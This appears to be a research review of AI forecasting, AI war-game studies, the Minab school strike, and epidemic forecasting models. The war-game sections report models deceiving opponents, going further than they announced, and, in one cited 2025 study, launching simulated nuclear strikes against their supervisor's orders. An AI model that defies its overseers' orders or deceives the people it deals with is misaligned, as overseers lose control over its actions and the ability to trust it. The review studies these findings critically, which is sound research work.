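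In a backtest, a model can sometimes deduce the answer from the fact that the question was included. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A model that knows it is taking a backtest in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because nobody could grade the question yet if she were still alive. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another allowed this kind of deduction.

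Telling a model to ignore the outcome doesn't solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models were told to forecast as if they had not seen the outcome. The review therefore casts doubt on several early claims that AI had matched superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The most careful of these claims came from *AIA Forecaster* (2025), whose system scored 0.108 in a backtest, against 0.111 for superforecasters. Its developers estimated that leakage affected 1.65% of their search results. They also tested the system on 64 open questions, too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's.

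### Results on open questions

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids leakage by using only questions that are still open when forecasters answer them. Half of the overall score comes from "dataset" questions, which a program generates from statistics such as share prices and counts of violent incidents. The other half comes from "market" questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

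*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that in October 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower scores are better). A year earlier, the typical member of the public had ranked second, behind superforecasters, but had since fallen to 22nd as models overtook them. By the following spring, the gap between the best model and superforecasters was 0.017 points, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that it would close in November 2026.

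In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer find a statistically significant difference between superforecasters and AI systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions. Superforecasters had been well ahead on those questions in April, scoring about 0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI (lower scores are better), according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

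Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its July reply, *Not So Fast*, objects that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, mostly working alone and rarely updating their forecasts, while the AI systems answered different questions two years later. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

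A second problem is that models can copy the market forecasts they are given. When GPT-4.5's prompt contained the current market forecast, its own forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's, so its 2025 score is a poor measure of its own ability. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that, as of August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 of them had done worse on market questions than the market price they received. None had reliably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest, so the people hadn't clearly improved on the market either. A market price is useful situation data because it sums up what many people know about an event, but a government worried about an event that nobody is betting on has no such price to consult.

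Metaculus compares AI and people on the same questions and hides the human forecasts from the bots, although the bots can still look up prices elsewhere. Each season, a team of ten professional forecasters, the Pros, competes with a team of leading bots. The table gives the bot team's average score per question relative to the Pros, where zero means the teams did equally well. The figures come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

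| Season | Bots' score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The differences in the two 2026 seasons could easily be due to chance. Individual Pros have kept more of their lead. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot, and in summer four did. In spring, the bots did better than the Pros on numerical questions and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though Metaculus warns that the samples were small.

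A simple bot from Metaculus, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, placed 33rd among 1,130 people in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which was open to the public. Many of those people answered only a few questions, though, and the bot also placed 33rd among the 54 who answered most of them. More elaborate agents held five of the top ten places in the summer cup in August.

All this is strong evidence that models don't need task examples to forecast ordinary political and economic events. It is weaker evidence about the decisions governments face, which often depend on how others will react. A minister considering sanctions may want to know how likely retaliation is with and without them. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional forecasts about a year ago, AI did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, as Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. The researchers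 expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test.

### How a good score can hide a missed surprise

Suppose forecasters answer 100 questions about possible coups, each in a different country, and one coup takes place. A forecaster who answers 1% every time scores

(0.99² + 99 × 0.01²) / 100 = 0.0099

A forecaster who gave that one coup a 50% chance and the others 1% scores 0.0026. Both scores look much better than the score of about 0.1 that leading models get on ForecastBench, but the first forecaster gave no warning of the coup.

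Real warnings are seldom that precise. A third forecaster might name ten countries at risk, including the right one, and give each a 10% chance and every other country 1%. Narrowing the list from a hundred countries to ten would be very useful to a foreign ministry, but it improves the score only from 0.0099 to 0.0091. If the same forecaster gave all ten countries 50%, the score would be 0.025, much worse than never giving a warning.

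The forecaster who gave the coup 50% has 74% less error than one who always answers with the base rate of 1%, and the one with the list of ten has 8% less. With only one coup, though, either result could be luck. Even a thousand questions would contain only about ten coups, which is still not many for comparing two good forecasters.

Rare events count for even less when a test mixes them with close calls. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions that have a 50% base rate and 50 that have a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate for the close calls has an average error of 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the base rate for the rare events but cuts the error on the close calls from 0.25 to 0.15 has a lower average error, about 0.1. A developer who picks the system with the best average may therefore pick one that is worse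 at predicting rare events.

Calibration, another common measure, has a similar weakness. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. In a conclave of 100 cardinals, giving each a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help predict the winner. Paleka and colleagues point out that someone who gives five front-runners 10% each, including the eventual pope, will look worse calibrated. They recommend also using the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. If a coup takes place, a forecast of 1% gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a forecast of one in a million gets almost exactly 1, but the logarithmic penalty is three times as large for the second forecast.

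Some habits that help in forecasting tournaments could make surprises harder to predict. In its prompt, Metaculus reminds the model that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is sound advice for most questions, but in 1962 it would have supported the CIA's mistaken estimate that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba.

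Tournament organisers also choose the questions, whereas real surprises are hard to forecast partly because nobody thought to ask about them. Pearl Harbor was a partial exception, since the officers who refused the war game had heard the idea. In Good Judgment's own trials, AI wrote poor forecasting questions on complex topics, sometimes assuming data that didn't exist or missing the political context.

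### Tests closer to a real surprise

No benchmark seems to be restricted to rare or unprecedented political events. ForecastBench's large share of security questions doesn't fill the gap. In a breakdown of 6,402 of its questions that Paleka and colleagues reproduce, 3,353 concerned security and defence, but all but 133 of those came from templates applied to a database of conflict statistics. These templates produce questions such as whether violence in a region will increase. Market questions can be closer to the problems governments worry about, but Good Judgment notes that they also include whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

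Some of the clearest forecasting misses have been about AI research itself. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI has since solved one. Events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, so this miss alone proves little. But Alexander reports that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, which looks more like a shared bias than bad luck.

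The closest thing to a test of forecasting a political shock is *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), which covers the war that began with US and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. The researchers chose 11 moments from the eve of the strikes to early March and wrote 42 questions about what would happen next. All the models had finished training before the war. For each question, the prompt contained up to 480,000 characters of news published up to that moment. The researchers left in repetitions and conflicting reports.

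On the eve of the strikes, the models generally rated war a serious prospect, because the United States had moved so many forces into the region that backing down would be damaging. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer described the build-up as "a trap of Trump's own making". GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash also identified the danger, but on a separate question about whether Washington might prefer sanctions or diplomacy, they gave much more weight to reports of progress at talks in Geneva. Claude was more consistent, rating diplomacy unlikely to remain the main strategy.

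The next day, several models also avoided the error that Brenner expects from systems trained on the past. A war between the same countries in June 2025 had lasted 12 days and stayed fairly contained. The models considered that precedent but argued that it no longer applied, partly because Iran's leaders had already survived one such attack. Their early answers still leaned towards rapid containment, and they predicted a longer conflict only as more news came in. They were most reliable on economic and logistical questions, and less reliable on political questions involving many parties.

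Li and colleagues present this as a case study, not a benchmark, and rely mainly on their own reading of the answers. They chose the moments and questions after the war had started. One of the questions for 27 February mentioned the announcement of "Operation Epic Fury", a strong hint that military action was coming. More importantly, the models assessed only one crisis, which did lead to war. Journalists had already reported the military build-up, so the models had the kind of evidence that the CIA lacked over Cuba. To measure how well models can warn of war, researchers would also have to test them on build-ups that did not lead to war and count the false alarms.

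## Command decisions in simulated military crises

A commander in a crisis has to forecast what will happen and decide what to do. Scholars of war have argued for leaving such decisions to people, mainly because wars provide too little reliable data for a machine to learn from and because data cannot settle what a country should be willing to risk. Language models have since played many war games, which are simulated conflicts in which players choose moves for one or more sides. The models can follow an unfamiliar scenario and argue for a move, but it is much harder to tell whether their moves are good.

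### Prediction and judgment

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) divide a decision into four parts: data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information from available data, so it includes recognising a ship in a photograph as well as forecasting its course. Judgment means deciding how good or bad each outcome would be.

Suppose a warship's software puts the chance that an approaching boat is hostile at 80%. Firing makes sense only if

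0.8 · B > 0.2 · C

where B is the benefit of stopping a hostile boat and C is the harm of hitting a fishing boat. The captain should therefore fire only if C is less than four times B. Better software might raise the 80% to 95%, and the limit would then be nineteen times B. But no sensor can measure C, because it depends on what the captain's government values.

Goldfarb, an economist, and Lindsay, a political scientist, argue that AI makes prediction cheaper and so makes judgment more valuable, just as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter. If people can specify in advance what to do about each prediction, a machine can take over the whole decision. If they can't, every new prediction calls for another human judgment. The two questions, how much data there is and how hard the judgment is, give a table with four cells:

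| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgment** | Machines do better (logistics and administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together (intelligence and planning) | People do better (strategy and command) |

Strategy and command are in the last cell for both reasons. Data is sparse partly because opponents want it to be. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that if AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever enemy will change the problem and "go beyond the training set" with new tactics, unexpected aims or poisoned data. They repeated the argument in a longer journal article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). Lindsay (2023) added that commercial AI benefits from institutional conditions that may be absent in war.

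### Inference to an explanation

Hunter and Bowen (2023) argue in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General* that command depends on abduction, or inferring an explanation from what one observes, while machine learning relies on induction, or extending a pattern from past cases to new ones. If an enemy abandons a town but leaves its supplies behind, induction would lead to the conclusion that the enemy is retreating, because most such withdrawals have been retreats. A commander reasoning by abduction would ask why the supplies were left and might suspect a trap. Hunter and Bowen hold that neither form of logic can replace the other, so "more data or more computing power" would not make AI very useful in command.

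If Hunter and Bowen are right, in-context learning doesn't help either. But *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* is about "narrow AI", and the journal received it on 3 November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Today's models regularly produce the kind of explanations Hunter and Bowen had in mind. To solve an ARC puzzle, a model must propose a rule that would explain the examples. In the forecasting study of the 2026 Iran war, several models gave reasons why the short war of 2025 was no longer a good guide. It would be hard to test whether the models only recombine explanations from their training text, and a commander would care more about whether an explanation was correct.

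*AI for Military Decision Making*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives a more modest warning that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. It calls such a difference a context shift, which is much the same as distribution shift. A related conference paper by Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, notes that developers had begun to advertise systems that both analyse battlefield data and act on it.

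War games partly test these claims. The prompt describes a crisis the model hasn't seen, and the model has to work out what is going on and choose a response.

### The first experiments

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) drew the most attention to the subject with a study in which five language models ran invented nations that could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five models escalated, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), though peaceful actions were more common and nuclear attacks were rare. The same paper describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models, in which some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders and stronger reasoning did not prevent this.

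*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the decisions of language models in a simulated crisis with those of 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams. In the scenario, small Chinese militia vessels confront a US aircraft carrier group near Taiwan. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. They then learned that it had misfired and killed Chinese crew members, and chose a response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, each simulating whole teams of experts.

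The two moves offered 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose actions about as often as the experts did in 16 cases, GPT-4 in 10 and GPT-4o in 9, so the more advanced models resembled the experts less. In the first move, all three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let the AI weapon pick targets.

The models imitated a team poorly. The simulated experts hardly disagreed with one another, and describing them all as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their decisions. A planner would have learned little from these models about how a particular group of officials would react.

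### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three newer models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The crises included a dispute over resources, a test of an alliance and a threat to a regime's survival.

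In each turn, a model went through three steps:

1. It assessed the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own ability to forecast.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could be different.

Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, described in words without numbers. Nuclear actions carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that made them more severe than the player intended, and the opponent couldn't tell it was an accident. Nine games had no deadline beyond a 40-turn limit, while the other twelve had a deadline set by the scenario.

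| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games in which it at least threatened a strategic strike | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

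At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Gemini once chose all-out nuclear war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice. Opponents reduced their own level of force after only 25% of 268 nuclear threats and strikes. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

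The models also deceived each other. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but at moderate levels of escalation it went further than announced 70% of the time. Gemini's actions matched its announcements about half the time, and it described its reputation for unpredictability as a tool. Nobody had told the models to bluff, though the game made bluffing easy by having them submit an announcement and an action separately.

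One game with a deadline illustrates the difference between induction and abduction. By Payne's account, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, often doing less than it announced. On turn 19, close to certain defeat, it chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini had expected a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of not following through.

A simple inductive rule, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, estimates the chance that an unbroken run of n events will continue:

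(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After 18 turns of restraint, the rule gives a 95% chance of restraint on the next turn. But GPT-5.2 might never launch a major nuclear attack, or it might launch one only when a deadline made defeat certain. Both explanations predict restraint in the first 18 turns, so those turns are not evidence for one over the other. Someone who thought the two equally likely at the start should still put the chance of an attack at the deadline at 50%.

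Gemini's forecast followed the inductive pattern. In another game, it suggested that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be cover for a strategic strike, but it still predicted only a threat. So a model can come up with the right explanation but give it too little weight. This is evidence against Hunter and Bowen's claim that machines cannot reason this way at all, though it is little reason to trust the models as commanders. People make the same mistake, as Israeli military intelligence did before the Egyptian attack of 1973.

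### What makes a model escalate

The rules of Payne's game may account for some of the escalation. After each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had taken the more forceful action, and a large enough lead won the game. Conceding usually meant losing territory, so a player that wanted to win had little reason to do it. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unwilling to capitulate, or that they considered any concession ruinous to their reputation.

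League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border dispute between two nuclear powers in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* and got a very different result. Their AI players described moves in their own words instead of choosing from a list. In the first two versions, the players set their own goals and avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third version, that side was told to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so the results don't prove that the objective caused the change. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the objective and the way players enter moves.

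*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 defence attachés and other military representatives from NATO countries. The crisis began with a Russian drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. ChatGPT used armed coastguard ships, a ban on oil exports, a protest to the United Nations and staged video footage, and it invented a legal justification that divided the allies. The attachés and outside experts on Russia found much of this realistic but considered the AI too rational and measured. It never made a direct nuclear threat. This caution could have come largely from its prompt, which included a penalty for escalation and did not describe Vladimir Putin's personal style.

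A model's training text could also affect its decisions. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that the classic books on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve at length, but that there is much less writing about how to back down or accept defeat. In public, governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and they voice their doubts in private. A model trained only on the public statements may therefore reflect a distorted picture of how leaders think.

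The largest test so far uses single decisions instead of whole games. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and the wording, asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. On the escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Seven of the eight models made such recommendations most often when advising North Korea.

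These rates look far lower than Payne's, but a long game gives a player many chances to escalate. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision had an independent 8% chance of being a nuclear threat or strike, 92% of games would contain at least one. Actual nuclear use made up at most 1.9% of any model's answers in the benchmark. At that rate, about 45% of games would include nuclear use, so game length can explain only part of Payne's 95%.

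The answers were also unstable. Across five runs of each question, with the options in a different order each time, only 43% of the escalation prompts got the same answer every time. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that even the language of a model's reasoning could change its decision. In one scenario, the model advises a nuclear power that is already certain to win against an opponent that can't retaliate. Given the same English prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Five of the nine models tested launched in most runs regardless of the language.

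CSET's warning about context shifts therefore still applies, even though the models could handle unfamiliar scenarios. Changes that should be irrelevant, such as reordering the options, can alter a model's decision. A commander who consulted a model only once could not tell whether it would recommend the opposite if asked again.

### No correct answers to check against

Researchers can check whether a decoded letter makes sense or a forecast comes true, but they can't check whether a simulated nuclear war unfolds realistically, because no two states have ever fought one. Running more games doesn't solve this. League and Dawson compare it to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer.

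Historical crises have known outcomes to compare with, but the models' training data includes accounts of them. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic war games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. They liken this to the experiments with base-nine arithmetic, in which models fell back on the usual rules. Invented crises reduce the problem but don't remove it. Payne deliberately kept the Cold War flavour so that the models could draw on what they knew, and argues that the three models played too differently to have been copying history. That is a reasonable reply to the charge of simple copying, but it doesn't show how the models would handle a crisis unlike anything in the strategy books.

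Comparing models with people is informative, but people's choices don't establish the right answer either. Lamparth and colleagues designed their scenario to have no best action. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with students in four crisis exercises, where each decision offered three to six options. The models chose the same option as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Picking at random would match the students 17% to 33% of the time, depending on the number of options, so there was little sign of agreement by the second round. It is unknown whether the models or the students made better choices.

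The models also explained their moves well. Together, the three wrote about 780,000 words of strategic reasoning, and Payne compares Claude's to graduate-level analysis. But a well-written explanation is weak evidence of good judgment. In one game, Claude was close to victory on the second-last turn before the deadline, but in an articulate analysis it mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

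### The strike on a school in Minab

Most military AI in use today helps staff find targets and plan operations but doesn't command anything. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report in *Beyond Targeting* that a US Army team of 20 using Palantir's Maven Smart System matched targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. The most disputed failure connected with such a system happened on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, when an air strike hit a primary school in Minab. At least 123 children died, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in Russian by Калинин (2026) in *Провал разведки и технологий*.

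According to press reports citing US officials, outdated intelligence, old imagery and too much reliance on AI led to the strike on an Iranian primary school. A Chinese summary of these reports, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), gives the details. US intelligence had identified the site as military years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst recorded the change in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information.

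A Palantir spokesperson said that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence. The company also says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon opened an investigation in March but had not released the results when The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had put off a related review of the intelligence. By 20 September, the United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike, according to 凤凰网. Until the Pentagon releases the results, the public can't tell how much Maven contributed, or whether a language model played any part.

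If the press reports are accurate, the failure happened because a piece of situation data, the 2019 note, never reached the people choosing targets, and not because of a shortage of past examples. AI systems have been trained on plenty of pictures of schools and football pitches. A language model with both records in its prompt might well have detected the conflict between them, but with only the old record it would have had no more evidence of an error than the staff did.

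Minab fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's category of risky automation, where the goal is clear but the data is bad. It also shows a weakness in the common assurance that a human makes the final decision. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that these systems shape the options before a person sees them and that people under time pressure find the recommendations hard to verify. An officer who believes the software has already checked the age of the intelligence may approve a strike without asking how old it is.

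### Two kinds of sparse data

Goldfarb and Lindsay's column for sparse data combines a shortage of task examples with a shortage of situation data. Separating the two gives the table a third row of data conditions:

| | Defined judgment | Difficult judgment |
|---|---|---|
| **Many past cases, good current information** | Automation (routine logistics) | People and machines together (intelligence and planning) |
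| **Few past cases, good current information** | Automation may now be possible (rerouting supplies after an unprecedented port closure) | Models can propose and criticise options, and people choose (responding to a new kind of blockade) |
| **Poor current information** | Automation is risky (targeting errors) | People decide, but they lack the facts too (a surprise attack) |

In-context learning makes a difference in the middle row. The war games support only a cautious version of that claim, since they show that models can generate plausible moves in a new crisis but not that the moves are wise. An enemy can no longer defeat a system just by using a tactic missing from its training set, because someone can describe the tactic in the prompt. But the enemy can still hide its actions, plant false reports or build a misleading record, as GPT-5.2 did, intentionally or not, in its game against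 Gemini.

The case for human command therefore rests more on judgment than it used to, and that part of the argument has held up fairly well. League and Dawson's players stopped avoiding war when one side received a new objective, and setting objectives is what Goldfarb and Lindsay mean by judgment. If nobody sets an objective, the model will still act on some set of priorities. Touchent's results suggest that these priorities can depend on something as arbitrary as the language the model reasons in, and no government should want that to affect its willingness to start a nuclear war.

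Language models blur the line between defined and difficult judgment, though. Georgia Tech quotes Lindsay asking whether some components of judgment can't be automated. Applying priorities that someone else has set may be a component that can. In 2020, automating a decision meant specifying the exact conditions for each action. Now a commander can write a paragraph of priorities, and a model can try to apply them to events that nobody foresaw.

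In a war game run by Lamparth and colleagues, a fictional president gave three priorities, in order: protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis with China. Adding these priorities to the prompt made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels, and made GPT-4 and GPT-4o less likely to choose a policy of holding fire unless fired upon. The models may have been following the order of the list, or they may have given too little weight to its last item. We can't tell which without knowing how much risk to American sailors the president would accept to avoid a war, and the instructions didn't include that.

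## Forecasting a new epidemic from its first weeks

When a new disease appears, governments have to decide about closures and hospital beds before anyone knows how fast it spreads. Forecasters have few comparable cases to learn from and poor information about the current one. But new counts come in every week, so they soon find out how good a forecast was. AI systems now forecast familiar respiratory diseases at least as well as expert teams do, but much less evidence exists on how well they forecast the first weeks of an unfamiliar disease.

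### AI in the first year of COVID-19

COVID-19 became the standard example of AI failing in a crisis for lack of data. In April 2020, Naudé concluded in *Artificial intelligence vs COVID-19* that AI had not yet made an impact and was unlikely to overcome its constraints in time to help much. Naudé blamed both a lack of data and an excess of it.

Two systematic reviews examined the tools that researchers had rushed out, most of which were meant to diagnose patients or predict who would become seriously ill, not to forecast the epidemic. In *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (2020), Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues appraised 145 models. According to *Predicting COVID-19 mortality with electronic medical records*, they called all 50 that predicted severity "poorly reported, highly biased, and overly optimistic". In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine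 learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020), Roberts and colleagues searched for models that read chest X-rays and CT scans. Of the 2,212 studies they found, 415 passed a first screening and only 61 of those passed a quality check. None of the 61 described a model fit for clinical use.

Scarce data explains some of this. One model that predicted deaths from CT scans was tested on 27 patients, and two others used 189 and 236. But the 27-patient study also made an error of method by reporting too narrow a confidence interval. It reported an AUC of 0.90, meaning that in 90% of pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the model would rate the one who died as higher risk. The reported 95% confidence interval was 0.87 to 0.93. By a standard formula, the interval for a sample of 27 is at least as wide as 0.78 to 1.

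Roberts and colleagues attributed the failures they found to flawed methods and biased data. For example, if the scans of infected patients come from one hospital and those of healthy people from another, a network can learn to recognise the hospital. A million more scans from the same two hospitals wouldn't fix that. By October 2020, when the review's search ended, the world had recorded more than 30 million cases, so researchers mainly lacked well-organised, shared records rather than patients.

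### What two weeks of counts can show

In the first weeks of an epidemic, though, the shortage is real. Suppose a city records 40 cases of a new disease in one week and 60 in the next. Cases have grown by a factor of 1.5, and six more weeks at that rate would bring the weekly count to 683. But small counts vary by chance. If they vary as independent random events do, the 95% interval for the weekly growth factor g is

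log g = log(60/40) ± 1.96 · √(1/40 + 1/60)

That puts g between 1.005 and 2.24. A six-week forecast multiplies the latest weekly count by g six times, so the uncertainty compounds, and the count in the sixth week could be anywhere from 62 to about 7,500.

A forecaster can narrow the range by waiting for more cases or by using experience with similar viruses. Suppose those viruses have typically grown by 35% a week, with 95% of them between a 9% weekly decline and a weekly doubling. Bayes' rule combines that prior with the two counts.

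| Information | Low | Middle | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of 40 and 60 | 62 | 683 | 7,500 | 121 |
| The same counts and the prior | 92 | 495 | 2,700 | 29 |
| Counts of 400 and 600, no prior | 3,200 | 6,800 | 14,600 | 4.6 |

The prior improves the forecast a good deal if the new virus resembles the old ones. If the virus is different, the prior will make the forecast narrower but wrong. No method, AI or otherwise, can get a much narrower range from the two small counts without assuming more about the disease.

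Even the large counts may be misleading. If the city had 400 infections in both weeks and its laboratories found 10% of them in the first week and 15% in the second, the count would rise from 40 to 60 although the epidemic wasn't growing. The counts also aren't enough to determine how many people each patient infects. If a patient typically passes the disease on after one week, growth by a factor of 1.5 a week means about 1.5 new infections per patient. If passing it on takes two weeks, the same growth means about 2.25. Someone has to trace who infected whom to tell these two cases apart.

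### Experience from other epidemics

Pretraining can supply the prior. A model can learn from past outbreaks that growth slows as fewer people remain susceptible, or that reports dip over holidays. It can't learn from them how transmissible a new pathogen is, what share of patients will need hospital care, or whether immunity to older diseases protects against it.

Because there are few real epidemics to learn from, some developers simulate them, much as TabPFN's developers invented tables. *Reservoir* (2026) is a large collection of simulated outbreaks. Mantis, a forecasting model trained only on simulated outbreaks, does not need to be fitted to a particular disease, and public health agencies in several countries now use it. Simulation also provides the true number of infections, which no real dataset contains.

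*Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (Lessler, 2026) describes Influpaint, an image-generating model trained on real and simulated flu seasons. Each season is represented as a picture, with weeks along one side, places along the other and brightness showing the number of hospital admissions. The model forecasts by filling in the weeks that haven't happened yet. It worked best when 30% of its training data was real and 70% simulated. In live forecasting between 2022 and 2025, it improved substantially from season to season, but its forecasts were still somewhat overconfident in the last one.

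A pretrained disease forecaster can also use news about the current outbreak. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) tested one on Thai data from 1980 to 2021, a period with several major policy changes. Marking the date of a policy change in the model's input reduced its errors without retraining, especially for forecasts that spanned that date.

Claims that a pretrained model can forecast data it has never seen need checking. *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026) found that the pretraining data for MOIRAI, a general forecasting model, included 76% of the datasets used to evaluate it. Even TimesFM, the least affected model examined, had trained on two of them.

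### Variant reports and policies as text

Numerical models have trouble using a report that a new variant escapes immunity, or an order to close schools. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing real-time infectious disease forecasting using large language models*, built PandemicLLM to read such texts alongside numerical data. Their 2024 preprint, *Advancing Real-time Pandemic Forecasting Using Large Language Models*, describes the design in more detail. Each prompt used about 300 words to describe one US state's population, health system, vaccination, recent hospital admissions, current policies and circulating variants in a given week. The model then predicted the trend in hospital admissions one or three weeks ahead, choosing from five options that ranged from a substantial decrease to a substantial increase.

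Du and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA2 on these prompts. Language models handle long series of numbers badly, so they used a small separate network to condense the admissions figures, which improved accuracy by 17% to 24%. Adding information about a new variant to the prompt improved the forecasts without retraining. For example, they added that the variant BQ.1 had a "significant growth advantage" over others. Laboratories had to sequence many samples to learn this, and no such report may be available in the first weeks of a new disease.

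The full dataset had 5,200 records, from 50 states over 104 weeks, and began in January 2021, a year into the pandemic. It therefore tests how a model handles new variants of a known disease. In *EpiEvolve*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter version of that test, fixing each week's forecasts before revealing any of that week's outcomes, for 81 weeks from June 2021. Their own system keeps its weights frozen and learns through its prompt. After each week, it writes a one-sentence comment on what each forecast got right or wrong, turns recurring errors into rules, and retrieves relevant cases and rules for the next forecast.

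| Method | Accuracy, BA.1 variant | Accuracy, BA.5 variant | Average accuracy | Weeks to recover after a new variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandemicLLM, unchanged | 71% | 43% | 56% | 5 |
| PandemicLLM, fine-tuned as results arrived | 70% | 46% | 57% | 5 |
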